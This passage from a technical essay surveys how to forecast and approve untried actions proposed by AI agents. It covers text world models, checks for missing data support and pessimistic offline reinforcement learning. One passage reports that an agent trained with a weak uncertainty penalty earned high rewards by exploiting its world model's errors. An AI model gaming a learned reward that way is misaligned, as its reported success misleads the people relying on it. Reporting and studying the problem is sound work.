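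Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 64.4% right, and a majority vote of five experts per pair got 48.9%. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raises the experts' score to 60%, only two pairs behind the system.

The closest test to an untried action used ideas that had never been published, some from an AI system and some from human experts. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline method and had 33 pairs after removing ties. The system they tested correctly predicted which method would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. Always picking the baseline could also beat 50% if most new ideas fail,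 but Wen and colleagues don't report a score for that rule.

Predictions about people's opinions have done much better. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

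Language models are well suited to predicting the results of survey experiments, because the intervention is often a text and the outcome is an answer to a question. A high correlation between predicted and actual effects does not show that the predictions are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect although every forecast is five times too large. Such forecasts are good enough for choosing the best message, but not for someone deciding whether to approve an action, who needs to know if its failure rate will stay below 10%.

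### Whose actions the training records contain

In the studies so far, models predict one result per experiment, but an agent that works in steps needs a prediction of the response to each action. Developers can train a language model to make these predictions from records of agents at work. Such a model is called a text world model, and its logging policy is the behaviour of the agents that produced the records.

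Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate text environments, mainly using records of GPT-4o acting in them. The environments included household tasks, school science experiments, text games and an online shop. The researchers then let seven agents act inside the trained model and replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the model work about as well as actions chosen in the real environment.

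For the Qwen model, the average ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in the first three environments and 0.67 in the shop, where the model had to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o in the shop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio also depended on the agent, and was often below 0.7 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They attribute this to its tendency to take actions that GPT-4o's records don't cover.

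A test of that explanation on the science tasks compared two world models, each trained on 4,000 records. One learned only from GPT-4o's records, and the other learned from 1,000 records from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

| Agent acting in the world model | Ratio, records from GPT-4o only | Ratio, records from four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
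| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average of the four agents in the mixture | 0.81 | 0.79 |

More varied records most helped GPT-4o-mini, which had done worst with the original records. Its gain was large in relative terms, but its replayed plans still succeeded in only 10.3% of tasks, up from 6.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, and the agents whose own records were in the mixture gained nothing on average. More varied records are therefore a partial remedy at best when the total amount of data stays the same.

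Li and colleagues also used the world model to check irreversible actions. In the online shop, where a purchase ends the task, the agent simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents completed more tasks, with gains from 1 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing up to 50 checks often gave smaller gains than allowing a few. Buying was a common action in the 70,000 training records from the shop, so the experiment shows that a text world model can catch mistakes with familiar actions, but it doesn't test unfamiliar ones.

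The newer *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers more kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches, phones and software development. The team trained its models on more than ten million recorded interactions and tested them on 2,170 predictions, using tasks from different sources than the training data. Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each predicted response against the real one for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

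The Qwen Team's largest model scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. This small difference means little because the Qwen Team also built the test. Further training on recorded interactions raised the Qwen model's score from 54.7 to 58.7. Factual accuracy remained the weakest of the five qualities throughout the last stage of training, even though it improved the most in relative terms.

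Factual accuracy covers details such as the contents of a particular file or the results of a particular search. A model can learn from millions of records how a command line formats its output, but those records don't contain a file that exists only on the user's machine. For the token cache, too, somebody has to look up this login server's expiry time and include it in the question.

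## Detecting that a prediction lacks support

A predictor returns a failure rate for 240 minutes in the same form as one for 60 minutes, so the approver can't tell from the output that no records support the 240-minute figure. She can instead compare the proposal with the records, or test how much the forecast changes when she varies something the records don't settle, such as which model to fit. The second method doesn't require access to the predictor's data, but it works only if the predictor behaves differently where the data run out.

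### Propensity and density

The simplest check is to estimate how likely past operators were to take the action in the same circumstances, and to flag the forecast if that probability is below a cut-off. In the log of 1,000 blocks, operators ran 10% of the low-load blocks at 60 minutes and none at 240, so a cut-off of 5% would flag a low-load forecast for 240 minutes but not one for 60.

A propensity is a share, so it doesn't depend on how many records there are. An action that operators took in 1% of blocks fails the 5% cut-off even if the log has a million blocks and therefore 10,000 examples of the action.

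If an action can take any value, the chance of each exact value is zero, and analysts use a density instead (the chance per unit). A fixed cut-off then depends on the unit. Suppose operators chose lifetimes evenly between 10 and 60 minutes. The density is 0.02 per minute, or 1.2 per hour, so a cut-off of 0.1 would reject every lifetime measured in minutes and accept the same lifetimes measured in hours. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies*, avoid this by fixing the total probability instead. For each set of circumstances x, they take the actions with the highest density until these add up to, say, 95% of the probability. An action outside this region A(x) counts as unsupported for x. Their non-overlap ratio is the share of cases for which that happens:

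τ(a) = P( a lies outside A(X) )

If the region ran from 10 to 40 minutes under low load and from 20 to 60 under high load, a lifetime of 50 minutes would have a ratio of 0.6, because it would be outside the region only under low load, which makes up 60% of the time. At 30 minutes the ratio would be 0, and at 240 it would be 1.

The region leaves out 5% of the operators' own actions, however long the logs are. Bao and Schomaker then replace each unsupported action with the closest supported one. That suits their medical example, in which patients who break a drug down quickly could reach a high concentration only on doses that doctors rarely prescribe. At the web service, it would replace the 240 minutes the agent proposed with 60 and forecast the effect of that setting instead.

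Decision trees can help explain why a propensity is low. The analyst fits small trees that predict the recorded action from one or two circumstances at a time, then lists every group in which an action hardly ever occurs. A typical result would be "weekend and high load: 0 of 110 blocks ran at 60 minutes". An engineer reading this can recall that the company freezes changes at weekends, which makes the violation structural. These trees miss groups defined by three or four circumstances and groups smaller than the analyst's minimum size. If an action never appears in the logs, the trees can only return a rule that covers every block.

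### Distance from the records

Propensities depend on how well a model predicts the operators' choices, but a geometric test doesn't need such a model. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proposed a test based on the convex hull of the recorded cases, the same shape that Koo and colleagues use to place their anchors. The test classifies a question about a point inside the hull as interpolation and one about a point outside it as extrapolation. King and Zeng prove that inferences farther from the data depend more on the choice of model, as happened with the four curves fitted to the token logs.

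The hull test uses no outcome data, so an analyst can run it before fitting a model. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, answer critics who had proposed measures that rely on assumptions about how the outcome behaves. They accept that the hull test may be too cautious if those assumptions are correct, but observational data can't show whether the assumptions hold.

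The test is most useful with few variables. Suppose a log has 1,000 blocks with 1,000 unrelated measurements each. A new, ordinary block has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low on any one measurement, and about an 86% chance of doing so on at least one of the 1,000. Any block that does so lies outside the hull, so the test would flag nearly every new block. The test can also miss unsupported predictions, because the hull includes gaps between the values tried. If operators had only ever used 10 and 60 minutes, 30 minutes would lie inside it.

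Measuring the distance from a new case to the nearest record can identify cases that fall in gaps in the data. Ecologists and geographers do this when they train a model on field samples and then use it to map a whole region. In *Predicting into unknown space* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma calculate a dissimilarity index by dividing the distance from each new case to its nearest training case by the average distance between training cases. *waywiser* (2023), a software package that includes the method, gives the cut-off as the 75th percentile of the index in the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Cases below the cut-off form the area of applicability. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes this as the area where the error measured in cross-validation (testing on held-out data)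 should still apply.

The recorded lifetimes differ pairwise by 20, 30 and 50 minutes, or 33 on average. A lifetime of 240 minutes is 180 from the nearest recorded one, and dividing by that average gives an index of 5.4. Leaving out each recorded lifetime in turn gives indices of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and a cut-off of about 0.98. The area of applicability therefore extends to about 92 minutes, far short of 240. But if tokens expired after 75 minutes, a lifetime of 90 minutes would be inside the area and about 15% of requests would still fail.

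The area of applicability also depends on how the analyst holds out data. If she leaves out blocks at random, another block with the same lifetime nearly always remains, so every index is zero and only the three recorded lifetimes count as applicable. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate the effect of the hold-out method with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. They draw one area for the error from spatial cross-validation and another for the error from random cross-validation, and they consider random cross-validation inappropriate for such data.

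Distance can also miss a decisive difference in one measurement when there are many others. If each block has 10,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary blocks are about 141 units apart. Moving one measurement ten standard deviations away raises that distance to about 142, a change too small to notice.

### Searching the training text

For a language model, the records are its training text. Developers often keep this text private, but a few publish it, including the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system that takes an OLMo model's answer and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in its training data. For one model, those data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

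The system does this quickly because it first sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase works much like looking up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the matching stretches made up of the rarest tokens, retrieves up to ten passages for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the search found one line of its arithmetic in the training data.

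An approver could search for the proposed action and its result in the same way. A passage reporting what happened at another service with a 240-minute cache would be valuable. But a match with the forecast's wording means little, because a phrase such as "about 2% of requests fail" could appear in documents about anything. Liu and colleagues warn that the retrieved documents are not causes of the answer or supporting evidence for it.

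Finding no match also means little, since the training text might use "four hours" where the proposal uses "240 minutes". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

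### Disagreement between predictions

Few approvers will have access to the predictor's training text, so many methods examine the predictor instead. These methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more of the right data would reduce. The usual approach is to train several models on the same data, or sample many versions of one model, and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions are close together where data are plentiful, because every version has to fit the same data, but they can diverge where data are missing.

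*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that robots use to predict the effects of their actions. It credits a method called PETS with making such ensembles an essential part of planning, but still lists calibrating uncertainty among the field's open problems.

Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, applied it to missing overlap. For a treatment that each patient either receives or doesn't, they predict the patient's outcome with the treatment, μ₁, and without it, μ₀, and estimate the effect as μ₁ − μ₀.

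If patients of a certain kind almost never received the treatment, then by Bayes' rule they are almost absent from the treated group, which is the data used to train the model of treated outcomes. Such a patient is therefore an unfamiliar input to that model, and existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty can detect this lack of overlap.

To get many versions of a network, Jesson and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, both in training and for each prediction. Every random choice gives slightly different weights ω and so a slightly different effect. The total variance of the effect for a patient x splits into two parts:

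Var[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = E[ Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, ω) ] + Var[ μ₁(x; ω) − μ₀(x; ω) ]

The average and the outer variance on the right are taken over the network's weights. The term with the expectation is noise in the outcomes, which more data does not reduce. The last term is epistemic uncertainty, because it comes only from differences between versions of the network. It is large if either prediction varies a lot between versions, so it rises when the records contain no patients like x and also when such patients received only one of the two options. If it exceeds a threshold, the system makes no recommendation.

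For one type of network, Jesson and colleagues also train on the missing cases. They take each recorded patient, flip the treatment and push the model back towards its starting assumptions for that pair of patient and treatment. This works because the missing pairs can be listed when a treatment has only two options, but there is no such list for an agent that can propose any action.

### Where uncertainty beats propensity

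Their clearest test uses images of handwritten digits as patients. Treatment helps the even digits and harms the odd ones.

| Digit | Images per 1,000 | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 500 | 56 | 444 |
| 2 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Each other digit | 56 | 28 | 28 |

Only one in nine of the nines received the treatment, but there are so many nines that the data contain twice as many treated nines as treated threes. The effect on nines should therefore be the easiest to estimate. An analyst who trims by propensity could reasonably choose cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.75, which correctly remove the twos but also start to remove nines, because their estimated propensities are low. Jesson and colleagues show that rejecting cases by propensity can be worse than rejecting them at random. When they rejected the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty, the remaining recommendations were wrong significantly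 less often than with either of the other methods.

They repeated the comparison on two standard benchmarks. One, IHDP, describes infants in a development programme. In a second version of it, they removed all unmarried mothers from the training data but kept them in the test data. The table gives the typical error of the effect estimates that remained after rejection, for one of six kinds of model.

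| Benchmark | Share rejected | Rejected at random | By propensity | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, no unmarried mothers in training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Using uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six kinds of model on all three data sets. Using propensity was little better than chance when half the population was missing from training, because propensity measures which treatment people received, not whether anyone like them is in the training data.

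The outcomes in these benchmarks are simulated. Every treatment in them has many records, so the missing cases are combinations of a familiar treatment and a particular kind of patient. By contrast, there are no records at all for a lifetime of 240 minutes. A network that modelled each lifetime separately would have no data for that one, and its predictions there would vary only as much as its starting assumptions allowed.

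### Five lines that agree

A model that treats the lifetime as a number will extrapolate, and several versions of it can extrapolate in the same way. Suppose an analyst resamples the service's logs five times and fits a straight line to each sample. The recorded averages differ slightly between samples by chance.

| Sample | Average at 10 minutes | At 30 minutes | At 60 minutes | Line's forecast at 50 minutes | Line's forecast at 240 minutes |
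|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | 1.40% | 2.00% | 1.81% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.40% | 1.95% | 1.77% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 1.40% | 2.05% | 1.84% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 1.20% | 1.45% | 1.95% | 1.79% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.20% | 1.40% | 2.05% | 1.84% | 5.1% |

The standard deviation of the forecasts is about 0.03 percentage points at 50 minutes and 0.3 at 240. The spread grows beyond the range of the data, so comparing the two values would raise a flag. But an approver who reads "4.9%, give or take 0.3" would hardly expect world B, where 40% of requests fail, about a hundred standard deviations from the forecast. All five models assume a linear relationship, so the spread measures only how much the slope could vary.

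Five decision trees would do worse. Each predicts its own 60-minute average for any longer lifetime, so their spread at 240 minutes is 0.05 points, the same as at 60, and gives no warning. Mixing kinds of model helps more than adding samples. At 240 minutes, the line, the two splines and the tree from the earlier comparison range from 2% to 13.2%, which is wide enough to serve as a warning, though it stops far short of 40%.

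Bayesian methods have the same limitation, but it is more explicit. They start from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible models, and update it with the data to get a posterior. Every possible log is equally probable in worlds A and B, so by Bayes' rule the logs don't change the odds between them. If the approver starts with a 30% chance for world B and 70% for world A, she ends with the same chances, and her forecasts for 240 minutes have a standard deviation of about 17 points. This spread is a useful warning, but she gets it only because she included world B in her prior. If her prior contains only straight lines, her forecasts are as tightly clustered as the five above.

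*Estimating PATE under positivity violations* (Maßmann, 2026) uses Bayesian trees where the treated and untreated groups overlap and splines where they don't. Because the method extrapolates, it doesn't have to drop part of the population. In simulations it was more precise than an earlier version when there were many circumstances to account for, and its intervals had better coverage. Its forecasts outside the overlap depend on the assumption that the trends fitted by the splines continue there.

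### Tests on robots

Recent work on robots tests these signals against real successes and failures. The problem is slightly different, because the signal has to predict whether the robot will fail at its task rather than whether a forecast is wrong. But the robot is also acting in situations its training data may not cover.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, study a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual signal is the disagreement between two separately trained copies. As an alternative, they look only at how far the current situation lies from the training demonstrations, using the model's own internal description of each situation. With Z for the recorded situations and z for the new one, the score is

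u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) · (K + λI)⁻¹ · k(Z, z)

Here k is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 with distance, K contains the similarities between recorded situations, and λ is a small constant. On the token logs, with a similarity that fades over about 20 minutes, the score would be almost 0 at 60 minutes, 0.08 at 50 and 1 at 240. The score doesn't depend on outcomes, so it is the same in worlds A and B.

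They tested both signals on ten simulated household tasks, judging each score by how closely high uncertainty on a task went with low success. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the disagreement between two copies and 0.75 to 0.77 for the distance-based scores, which were up to 50 times faster to compute. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Before the model received extra demonstrations, it had seen only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven, so a score did well if it could tell seen tasks from unseen ones. Within a single task, no score predicted success well at first, partly because the same starting position led to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

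Keller and colleagues then deliberately changed the starting situations. In one test, they gave the robot an instruction from a different task that named objects missing from the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, but their combination was not. Scores based on only the instruction or only the camera images couldn't detect the change, whereas those based on the combined description detected it almost perfectly. The combination of 45-minute tokens with a 60-minute cache poses the same problem. But combining all the inputs can also hide an error in one of them. When the robot's reported position was wrong by 3 cm, one of the combined scores did no better than guessing, while a score based only on the robot's own state detected the error every time.

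*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a method that avoids training a second copy of the model. Lee and Har make four variants of one model by adding small random changes to its weights, then measure how much the planned movements differ among the variants and the original. They compared this with running the unchanged model several times with different random noise, and with detectors that only measure novelty. The test covered 6,000 simulated attempts, with objects moved, scenes altered or objects changed in appearance. The score below is the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher warning level than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing.

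| Signal | Average | Range over the 12 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 0.866 | 0.640 to 0.961 |
| Unpredictability of planned positions, same model | 0.843 | 0.428 to 0.951 |
| Repeated runs of the same model | 0.814 | 0.484 to 0.948 |
| Novelty, learned by a second network | 0.736 | 0.542 to 0.968 |
| Novelty, distance to clusters of past cases | 0.625 | 0.362 to 0.948 |

The novelty detectors worked very well on some test sets and were useless on others. A score of 0.362 means that successful attempts usually looked more novel than failed ones. The ranking changed on a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and was then given a black one. The method that learned novelty with a second network came first, scoring 0.948 against 0.862 for the method that changed the weights.

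The size of the random changes strongly affects the score. On the real arm, the best size scored 0.75 and one three times larger scored 0.40. Lee and Har chose the best size using 30 attempts with the green cup, ten of which had failed. An approver considering an untried action has no failures of that action to tune on.

### Why conformal ranges need overlap

Lee and Har also used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases, to decide how high the score must be to count as a warning. In simulation, they took the highest score from each of 50 successful attempts under familiar conditions and used the 49th smallest as the threshold. The highest score from a new successful attempt under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 2 in 51 chance, or about 4%, of exceeding the threshold. This requires no assumption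 about the model.

The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar, successful attempts. It doesn't cover missed failures, and it no longer holds once conditions change, as Lee and Har point out. They could only measure the result under the changed conditions.

The same reasoning gives ranges for forecasts. An analyst can take the predictor's errors on held-out blocks and add a margin that covers 90% of them, but those errors come only from blocks at 10, 30 and 60 minutes. A weighted version of the method allows for new cases that follow a different distribution. It weights each block, including the new one, by its probability under the proposal divided by its probability under the logging policy. Because the new block's error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The range is therefore finite only if the new block carries no more than 10% of the total weight.

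At 240 minutes, every held-out block has weight zero because the proposal never produces a lifetime of 60. The new block's weight is one divided by zero, so it receives all the weight and the range is 0 to 100%, the worst-case bound again.

Weighted conformal prediction reveals missing support by returning an infinitely wide range, but it can't make up for the missing data. Suppose operators had chosen 240 minutes at random in one block out of a thousand. Each such block has the same weight as the new one, so a 90% range is finite only if the logs contain at least nine of them. Collecting nine takes about 9,000 blocks on average, or about six years of logs with six-hour blocks.

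### Asking the model

The easiest signal to get is a language model's own statement of how sure it is, but it has done poorly in the tests so far. In Koyun's clinical-trial test, the models' ranges were much too narrow, and in SciPredict, their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

The probabilities a model assigns to its own words may not be a reliable measure of uncertainty either. Keller and colleagues tried two such measures on their robot model, and neither was clearly related to success (rank correlations of −0.09 and −0.14). Both measure how spread out one model's output is, but a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Asking a language model the same question ten times has the same drawback.

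It may be better to ask the model for a source that a person can check, such as a log, study or manual that gives the result of this action. If the model cites the login server's manual, the approver can open it. If it cites only a similar case, she at least knows that the forecast is based on analogy.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
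| Propensity or density threshold | Recorded actions and circumstances | Actions that were rare or absent in these circumstances | The number of records behind a small share |
| Decision-tree rules | The same | Groups that hardly ever got an action, in readable form | Small groups and complicated combinations |
| Convex hull | Numerical measurements | Values and combinations beyond the recorded ones | Gaps inside the hull; with many measurements it flags almost everything |
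| Distance to nearest record | A measure of distance | Gaps as well as remote values | One decisive difference among thousands |
| Search of training text | Open training text | Passages with the same wording | Paraphrases and analogies |
| Ensembles and Bayesian spread | Several versions of the predictor | Cases where versions that fit the data differ | Errors that all versions share |
| Conformal ranges | Outcomes from the same kind of case | The usual size of error on such cases | Everything else, unless weighted, and then the range is useless |
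| Self-report | The model | Little, in tests so far | Confident mistakes |

For a lifetime of 240 minutes, any check against the recorded lifetimes immediately gives the right warning, so the approver needs only a list of past settings. Complex methods matter when an action has a long description or combines many familiar parts.

### Limits of any detector

No detector is guaranteed to recognise every unfamiliar case, because a method that learns only from familiar examples must rely on assumptions about where the unfamiliar ones will be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, studies when such learning is possible. One case it covers has a finite set of possible inputs, a single familiar class, and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is then learnable only if the method can choose among every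 possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, apart from the rule that flags all of them as unfamiliar.

A method that can only draw intervals, as the convex hull does for a single setting, cannot detect a gap between familiar values. If 10 and 60 minutes are familiar and 30 is not, every interval that contains both familiar values also contains 30, and more data won't help.

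Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these worst-case results too pessimistic in several cases, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The negative results require a single amount of data that is enough in every possible world. If the amount may depend on the world, detection becomes learnable in several of these cases. But the approver doesn't know which world she is in, so she can't tell from these results whether her logs are long enough.

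Even a perfect detector would measure how unfamiliar an action is, which differs from how wrong the prediction is. An action of 240 minutes is equally unfamiliar in worlds A and B, but it does no harm in world A. Keller and colleagues found that the robot's success generally fell more under changes that their scores detected more easily, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Mild image noise raised the warning without reducing success. Among changes that one score detected almost perfectly, the loss ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure, while some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately reduced success by about 40 points. An approver who refuses everything unfamiliar would turn down many harmless actions.

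The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the agent proposes a 60-minute lifetime, which was used in 240 of the 1,000 logged blocks, but the login server's owners cut token validity to 30 minutes the evening before. About 40% of requests would then fail. The logs record load and lifetime but not token validity, so every signal would still indicate good support: the propensity is high, the distance to the nearest record is zero, all five lines predict about 2%, and the conformal range is narrow.

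## Deciding whether to approve an unsupported action

A detector can warn the approver that no records support her forecast for 240 minutes, but she still has to decide. Suppose that approving the change gains 10 units in world A, where the longer lifetime saves work for the login server, and loses 200 in world B, where 40% of requests fail. Refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability of world B, approval is worth on average

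10 · (1 − p) − 200 · p

This is above zero only if p is below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

p can't be estimated from the logs, because every possible log is equally likely in both worlds. A base rate of one outage in twenty configuration changes would give a p of 5%, and approval would then lose half a unit on average. But that base rate ignores the size of the change, which makes it a poor guide this close to the threshold.

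Assuming that the failure rate changes smoothly doesn't settle the matter either. If the value of the change falls in a straight line from 10 at a 2% failure rate to −200 at 40%, approval breaks even at a failure rate of about 3.8%. The record at 60 minutes guarantees a rate that low only if failures rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a minute, but the logs already contain a rise of 0.02.

### Refusing and deferring

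A decision-maker who refuses the action assumes that current practice is acceptable. Refusing gives up the 10 units in world A, or 7 units on average if p is 30%. It also leaves the row for 240 minutes empty, so the same proposal will be just as unsupported next month.

Deferral passes the decision to somebody else, as Madapathi's planner did when it predicted that every candidate action would be unsafe. It takes time, and it helps only if the other person can find out something that isn't in the logs, because a reviewer with the same logs could only guess p. The login server's owner can open the configuration file and learn which world the service is in. At p = 30% that answer is worth 7 units, because the approver would then approve only in world A.

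### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Pessimism, an automatic form of caution in offline reinforcement learning, lowers each forecast according to how uncertain it is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why this helps when a planner picks the action with the best forecast. That action may have been tried only once, with a lucky result. They call this a spurious correlation, because the same data produce both the error in the forecast and the choice of action.

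Their remedy requires a margin Γ(a) for each action, wide enough that with high probability every forecast is within its margin of the truth. The learner then picks the action with the highest forecast minus margin. Write μ for the true values, μ̂ for the forecasts, â for the action the learner picks and a* for the best action. Then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The outer steps hold because the forecasts are within their margins, and the middle step holds because the learner picked â. So the learner loses at most 2Γ(a*), which depends only on how well the records cover the best action, not on how badly the forecasts overrate the others. Jin and colleagues prove the same bound for sequences of decisions, with the margins added up along the best policy's path.

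More than 999 times in 1,000, the planner that chose among fifty supported options and fifty unsupported ones passed over a supported option with a true value of 1. If it subtracts three standard deviations from each forecast, it picks that option more than 99 times in 100. This margin doesn't rule out unsupported options, because one with a true value of 5 would still usually win.

At 240 minutes, a valid margin must cover both worlds, which are 38 points apart, so it must be at least 19 points. If 240 minutes is the best setting, the guarantee is then almost uninformative. A narrower margin requires an assumption. Jin and colleagues give a formula for the margin when outcomes are a linear function of known features, and it uses only the features of the action and of the records. Suppose the approver fits a straight line to equal numbers of blocks at 10, 30 and 60 minutes and applies the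 formula. The margin at 240 is about six times the margin at 60, but both shrink towards zero as the logs grow, even though no block ever ran at 240. In world B, the line's forecast would still be 35 points too low.

### MOPO's penalty and MOReL's halt

Two methods from 2020 apply pessimism to a learned model of the environment, inside which the agent practises. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

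r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error in predicting the next state, and λ converts that error into lost reward. If u really is an upper limit everywhere, no policy's penalised total in the model can exceed its true total. The theoretical λ can be severe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 costs almost as much as the largest reward available in one step.

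The program that Yu and colleagues tested has no such limit. It trains several networks that each predict the next state and its standard deviation, and it uses the largest predicted standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this lacks theoretical guarantees, and they leave λ for the user to set. Later methods of this kind typically use the disagreement between networks, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

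*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off. It classifies a pair of state and action as "known" if the model's error there is guaranteed to be small, and "unknown" otherwise, even if the model happens to be right. An unknown pair sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it keeps receiving a large negative reward. In practice, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of four networks differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

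*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode at an unknown pair and gives zero reward from then on, without the large negative reward. This deters an agent only if continuing is worth more than zero. If the web service counted each failed request as −1, a halted episode would earn the same reward from then on as a service that never fails.

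Yu and colleagues tested whether a penalised agent can benefit from going beyond its data. They trained the agent on records of simulated robots that had learned to run forward, but rewarded it for a different behaviour.

| New task | Best recorded attempt | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-like robot jumps while running | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Four-legged robot runs at an angle of 30 degrees | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

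The penalised agents beat the best attempt in their data on both tasks, by a small margin on the second. Results on standard benchmarks are mixed. When the data for a hopping robot combined expert and weaker attempts, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where 100 is expert level, while a program that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also finds that MOPO often fails to reach expert level when the data contain expert behaviour. Over the same 12 benchmark data sets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6.

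Neither method makes up for poor records. MOReL's hopping robot scored 2,354 points with data from an untrained policy that acted at random, compared with 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy takes actions outside the data, any method that learns only from those data can, in the worst case, fall about as far short of that policy as MOReL does.

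*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later reported that the penalties are good at identifying where the model's predictions are wrong, but less accurate at identifying cases far from the data, where a model sometimes still predicts well. This helps an approver if the penalties still find the errors for a proposal as far from the data as 240 minutes, but tests on simulated robots can't establish that they do.

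The size of the penalty also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained a four-legged robot with different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the agent earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors. At 2 or above, the agent became too cautious. A value of 1 worked best, but the study found this by evaluating the finished policies, and an approver can't do that with an action she hasn't allowed.

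### Restricting what the agent may choose

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies systems that learn a rule for single decisions, such as which product to recommend, by reweighting logged outcomes. If the logs have no records of some actions, such a system can be misled even with unlimited data. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported and each would earn −1, the weighted estimate leaves them out and gives −0.1, so the two policies look equally good.

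They compare three remedies:

- Restricting the actions removes every unsupported action and rescales the chances of the rest. The estimates are then unbiased, but the system can never pick an unsupported action, even if similar ones did well. It also has to recompute what past policies would have done at every decision.
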